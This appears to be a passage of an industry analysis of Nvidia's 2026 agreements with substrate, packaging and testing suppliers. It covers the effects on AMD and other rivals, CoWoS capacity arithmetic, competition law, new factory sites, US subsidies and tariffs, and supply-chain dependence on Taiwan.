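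These reports are about TSMC's packaging and about memory, which the October agreements don't cover. Wang expected high-end substrate capacity to fall short of demand in 2026 and the gap to widen in 2027 and 2028. But AMD and the big cloud companies, like Nvidia, have booked capacity through 2028.

### What rivals have reserved

In May, five months before Nvidia's agreements, AMD (2026) promised to invest more than $10 billion in Taiwan's chip industry. Its partners include SPIL, Unimicron and Kinsus, which also have agreements with Nvidia. AMD and SPIL are developing a package that connects chips with small bridges and doesn't depend on TSMC's CoWoS. AMD hasn't said how it will divide the money or how many years the investment will take.

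Ibiden is also expanding for Intel. It announced its ¥151 billion investment on 29 October, eight days after Nvidia's announcement, and the new capacity should serve Intel from 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Ibiden expands AI packaging substrate capacity for Intel from 2029*). Wang reports that substrate makers don't want to commit everything to one customer, because a fall in that customer's demand would leave their factories idle. AMD, Intel and Broadcom are willing to share the risk of expansion.

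AMD has been able to grow so far. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in October that supply had increased during 2026 and would increase substantially in 2027 (AsiaOne, *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says*, 2026). Amazon has gained more of TSMC's 3nm wafer capacity, although Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's most advanced lines (Chen, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, 2026).

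快科技's *台积电订单排名出炉* (2026) summarises Morgan Stanley's forecasts of demand for CoWoS wafers. It gives Nvidia's 2027 demand as 910,000 chips, but the figure must refer to wafers, since AWS alone is installing Nvidia accelerators at a rate of more than a million a year.

| CoWoS wafers wanted | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's accelerators | 650,000 | 910,000 |
| Everything else | 744,000 | 1,784,000 |
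| Total | 1,394,000 | 2,694,000 |
| Nvidia's accelerators as a share | 47% | 34% |

"Everything else" includes Nvidia's own general-purpose processors, so its full share is somewhat higher. Even so, the bank expects Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging to fall in 2027 and AMD's to rise. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) also reports this.

TSMC probably can't supply all of this. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts its capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and Morgan Stanley expects 200,000 by the end of 2027. If capacity grows steadily between those dates, TSMC can process about 1.98 million wafers in 2027. If Nvidia's accelerators get everything they need, that leaves:

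**1.98 million − 0.91 million = 1.07 million wafers**

That is 44% more than the other products needed in 2026, but only 60% of what they are expected to need in 2027. Rivals can therefore sell more and still face a shortage. Nvidia's accelerators would take 46% of TSMC's output, close to the "more than half" reported in January.

### Whether Nvidia's money adds capacity

The main reply to the complaint is that Nvidia pays for factories that suppliers would not otherwise build. Huang made this argument at the March conference, using memory as his example. He said that if Nvidia tells a memory maker it will use a new plant's output, the maker can take that promise to a bank.

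The argument fits the hold-up problem, in which suppliers that carry all the risk build too little. But extra capacity helps rivals only if it is large enough. Suppose, hypothetically, that substrate factories make 100 units a month, of which Nvidia takes 40 and its rivals take 60. Nvidia then reserves 2.5 times as much as before, or 100 units.

| Total capacity after expansion | Nvidia's share | Left for rivals |
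|---|---|---|
| 130 | 100 | 30 |
| 160 | 100 | 60 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 |

Rivals end up with fewer substrates if total capacity grows by less than the 60 units that Nvidia adds. If their own demand also doubles, they don't get enough even in the last case. However, judging Nvidia's effect fairly would mean comparing these results with what suppliers would have built without its money, which nobody outside the companies knows. Amkor, for example, was already planning to expand in Gwangju but had tripled its budget by October.

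The new lines will do little for rivals while the contracts last. Nvidia describes the extra capacity at Kinsus and its contracted packaging capacity at SPIL as "dedicated to NVIDIA". KYEC has reserved only an agreed amount of its US capacity for Nvidia, so it may be able to sell the rest to others. No company has said whether rivals could use the lines reserved for Nvidia when they are idle.

A supplier with a line dedicated to Nvidia can still serve other customers. Ibiden, Unimicron, Kinsus and SPIL all work with Nvidia's rivals, and the lines Nvidia funds may free their other lines for those customers. This would be the best outcome for AMD and Intel, because they would face less competition for capacity at the existing factories without paying for the new ones.

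The expansion will work only if the suppliers can get enough materials, machines and engineers. Glass cloth is already scarce. In July, equipment makers needed at least seven to nine months to deliver packaging machines, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). A chip designer whose packager is at the back of the queue for these machines could lose most of a product generation. SPIL's engineers have to develop packages for AMD alongside their work for Nvidia.

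Rivals may lose some of Samsung Electro-Mechanics' existing output to Nvidia well before most of the new factories open, so 2027 is likely to be their hardest year.

For rivals such as AMD, access to components matters more than their price. If a substrate costs $100 (an invented figure), a 30% increase adds $30 to an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. AMD can easily pay that, but it loses the whole sale if it can't get the substrate.

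When the contracts end, rivals could benefit from the factories Nvidia helped finance. KYEC has tested chips for AMD for years, so it could move testers to AMD's work fairly easily once Nvidia has used up its credit. A substrate line would take longer to switch. But Nvidia may renew its reservations, and if AI spending has collapsed by then, rivals will have little use for cheap capacity either.

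Large rivals will probably manage because they can make the same kind of deal, but small designers that can't afford to prepay face a serious risk of being shut out until about 2029. Nvidia is still looking for more suppliers. Wang reports that it was in talks with the Austrian substrate maker AT&S and with Nan Ya PCB, one of AMD's partners in Taiwan.

### Competition law

It is unclear whether any competition authority is examining the October agreements, but authorities have investigated Nvidia over other matters. In September 2025, China's market regulator said a preliminary investigation had found that Nvidia broke the country's anti-monopoly law, in a case about its purchase of the networking company Mellanox. French officials reportedly raided Nvidia's offices in 2023 in an inquiry into graphics cards.

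American courts worry about a capacity reservation mainly when it closes off a large share of the market to rivals for a long time. They seldom object when that share is below about 30% to 40%. Nvidia's share of high-end substrates isn't public, so it is hard to say whether it exceeds that range. Its share of CoWoS may well exceed it, but a court would also consider whether the contracts lead to new factories.

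A rival could argue instead that Nvidia buys more than it needs in order to deprive others of supply. In *Weyerhaeuser*, a 2007 case about sawmills and logs, the US Supreme Court made this very hard to prove. A plaintiff must show that the buyer paid so much for its inputs that it lost money on what it made from them, and that it could expect to recover the loss later. Nvidia keeps more than 70% of its revenue after production costs, so it is far from losing money on its accelerators.

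### The new sites by country

Taiwan has the most projects, followed by South Korea. The table combines the October agreements with Nvidia's July and November agreements for packaging and substrates.

| Country | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | | Unimicron substrates (second quarter); SPIL optical engines (mid-year); Kinsus substrates (second half); more testing | SPIL optical engines double again (by year-end) | SPIL packaging (mid-year) |
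| South Korea | Samsung Electro-Mechanics substrates, existing lines | | Amkor interposer wafers (by year-end) | Samsung Electro-Mechanics substrates, Sejong and Busan |
| Japan | | | Ibiden substrates (first quarter) | |
| Singapore | | Testing (February) | | |
| United States | | KYEC testing (April) | Amkor packaging (early in the year, on its 2025 schedule) | |

Unimicron's KF expansion is at its Guangfu plant in Hsinchu, according to Wang. In September, the company also bought a factory in nearby Hukou from the tyre maker Bridgestone for more than NT$10 billion (about $308 million), reportedly with strong backing from Nvidia. The Hukou project has no published date.

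In November 2025, Lee and Hsiao reported in *Nvidia partners with Amkor, SPIL, and Menlo Micro* that Nvidia was working with Amkor and SPIL to add packaging and testing capacity in the United States. Amkor has since received an agreement for Arizona, but both of SPIL's 2026 agreements are for Taiwan.

### The US manufacturing announcement of 1 December

Nvidia's release of 1 December covers a much wider group of companies than the October agreements, and many of the factories are projects that the companies had already announced. NVIDIA names Amkor, Corning, Lumentum, Micron, Texas Instruments, TSMC and Wistron as partners. IT之家's *英伟达联合供应链伙伴扩大美国制造* (2026) lists the sites and jobs:

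| Company | Place | Product | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | Idaho, New York and Virginia | Memory | More than 90,000 supported |
| Texas Instruments | Texas and Utah | Chips, from seven plants | More than 60,000 supported |
| TSMC | Arizona | Chips, from its first three plants | 6,000 |
| Amkor | Peoria, Arizona | Advanced packaging | More than 3,500 |
| Corning | Three new US plants | Optical connections | More than 3,000 |
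| SLB | Shreveport, Louisiana | Modular data-centre equipment and cooling | Nearly 1,800 |
| Wistron | Fort Worth, Texas | Computing systems | More than 500 |
| Crusoe | Colorado and Oklahoma | Modular data centres and electrical equipment | More than 500 |
| Lumentum | Greensboro, North Carolina | Optical devices | More than 400, including existing jobs |

Nvidia took the headline figure of more than 300,000 manufacturing jobs from a Stanford policy brief. It is an estimate of the jobs that all US data-centre investment in 2026 could support, including spending on equipment from Nvidia's rivals. The jobs in the table for these companies total about 166,000. Micron and Texas Instruments account for 150,000 of them, and "supported" jobs usually include those at other companies. The rest total about 16,000.

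Micron's plan to spend more than $250 billion on American factories and research is the most relevant to Nvidia's shortages, because memory is the scarcest part. Texas Instruments plans to spend more than $60 billion, but it mostly makes simpler chips for jobs such as managing power.

Wistron's plant is already running. It cost $700 million and makes boards that combine Nvidia's accelerators with general-purpose processors, according to NVIDIA's *Built in Fort Worth*. Its output should reach tens of thousands of boards a month during 2026.

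The main new product is a data centre in a container, which Foxconn will build in Houston and Nvidia expects to launch in early 2027. Foxconn will install and test the Vera Rubin computers, networking, power supply and liquid cooling before shipping it. A customer with a prepared site could have it running in as little as 14 days, according to 自由時報's *輝達攜台積電、鴻海、緯創擴大美國AI製造 資料中心投資估支撐逾30萬個製造業工作機會* (2026). This would speed up construction, but the customer would still need land and a power connection.

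Nvidia also plans to train data-centre workers. A pilot with a branch of the electricians' union IBEW should reach about 6,000 qualified electricians and 2,400 apprentices in its first year.

In the release, Nvidia repeats its plan to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States, a target it first announced in April 2025 for the following four years. That would average $125 billion a year, only 17% of the $742 billion in revenue that Nvidia's forecast implies for fiscal 2028. The $500 billion also appears to be the value of finished systems, so it would include memory and other parts from Asia.

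### Tariffs and tax credits

The US government subsidizes companies that build in the United States. In 2025 Congress raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35% of qualifying investment for projects that start construction before the end of 2026. The credit also covers packaging plants. Amkor plans to start the second phase of its Arizona campus in late 2027, so that phase could miss the deadline unless Congress extends it or the tax authorities treat both phases as one project. Amkor also won a federal grant of up to $407 million for Arizona in 2024.

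Tariffs are a weaker reason, at least on the terms President Trump set in January 2026. He put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips but exempted those for American data centres, which are the ones Nvidia most needs to import. He left open the possibility of broader tariffs later. In the same month, the United States agreed to let Taiwanese companies that build chip plants in America import a limited quantity of chips without paying such tariffs. TSMC clearly benefits, but it is less obvious how the rule would apply to KYEC, which tests other companies' chips.

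Most of the October expansion is in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, where the suppliers already have factories, trained staff and approved production lines. Neither policy explains this choice of locations, and for substrates these advantages seem to have outweighed the American tax credit.

### Dependence on Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and could blockade or invade it, and the island has frequent earthquakes. Nvidia's dependence on Taiwan is therefore a risk to the whole AI industry. The agreements reduce this dependence at some steps, but if Taiwan's factories stopped, the scarcest part elsewhere would set Nvidia's output. These shares are invented:

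| Share of Nvidia's needs available outside Taiwan | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 10% | 10% |
| Advanced packaging | 5% | 20% |
| Substrates | 50% | 60% |
| Testing | 10% | 25% |
| Accelerators Nvidia could build | 5% | 10% |

Packaging is the first limit on the output that would survive, so expanding it in South Korea and Arizona doubles that output. Wafers then become the limit, and more packaging or testing abroad would make no difference until TSMC made more processors outside Taiwan.

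NVIDIA reports that TSMC's plant in Phoenix, Arizona, is producing Blackwell wafers in volume, but Vera Rubin's processors use a newer process than Blackwell's. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, TSMC's own packaging plants in Arizona should start mass production by 2028, around the same time as Amkor's.

From 2028, Nvidia might be able to make some accelerators without sending any parts through Taiwan. TSMC would make the processors in Arizona and Amkor would package them nearby, using memory from South Korea and substrates from Ibiden or Samsung Electro-Mechanics. KYEC could test them in Texas, and Wistron could put them on boards in Fort Worth. The volume would be small, and a war over Taiwan could disrupt shipping from South Korea and Japan as well. But a small supply would be much better than none, and the extra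 sites also protect Nvidia against lesser problems, such as a fire at one plant.

Nvidia is also becoming more dependent on Taiwan in some ways. All of SPIL's new optical engines will come from Taiwan, so a shutdown there would stop production of the new switches even if accelerators were available from elsewhere. Unimicron's Guangfu plant and Kinsus's Taoyuan campus are in the north-west of the island, close enough together that one large earthquake could damage both.

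In May, Huang announced plans to invest about $150 billion a year in Taiwan. He called Nvidia the largest purchaser in Taiwan's supply chain, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia has capacity to supply robust AI growth despite constraints*. Much of the planned investment is therefore probably ordinary purchasing. If all of it is, it would equal about 71% of the $211 billion in production costs that Nvidia's forecast implies for fiscal 2028. The new sites outside Taiwan may reduce its share of Nvidia's production, but Nvidia's purchases there are still likely to grow.

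TSMC, KYEC, Foxconn and Wistron are all Taiwanese, and their American factories are also likely to need engineers and technical help from Taiwan for years. A crisis there could therefore slow production in Texas and Arizona even if the factories used no Taiwanese parts.
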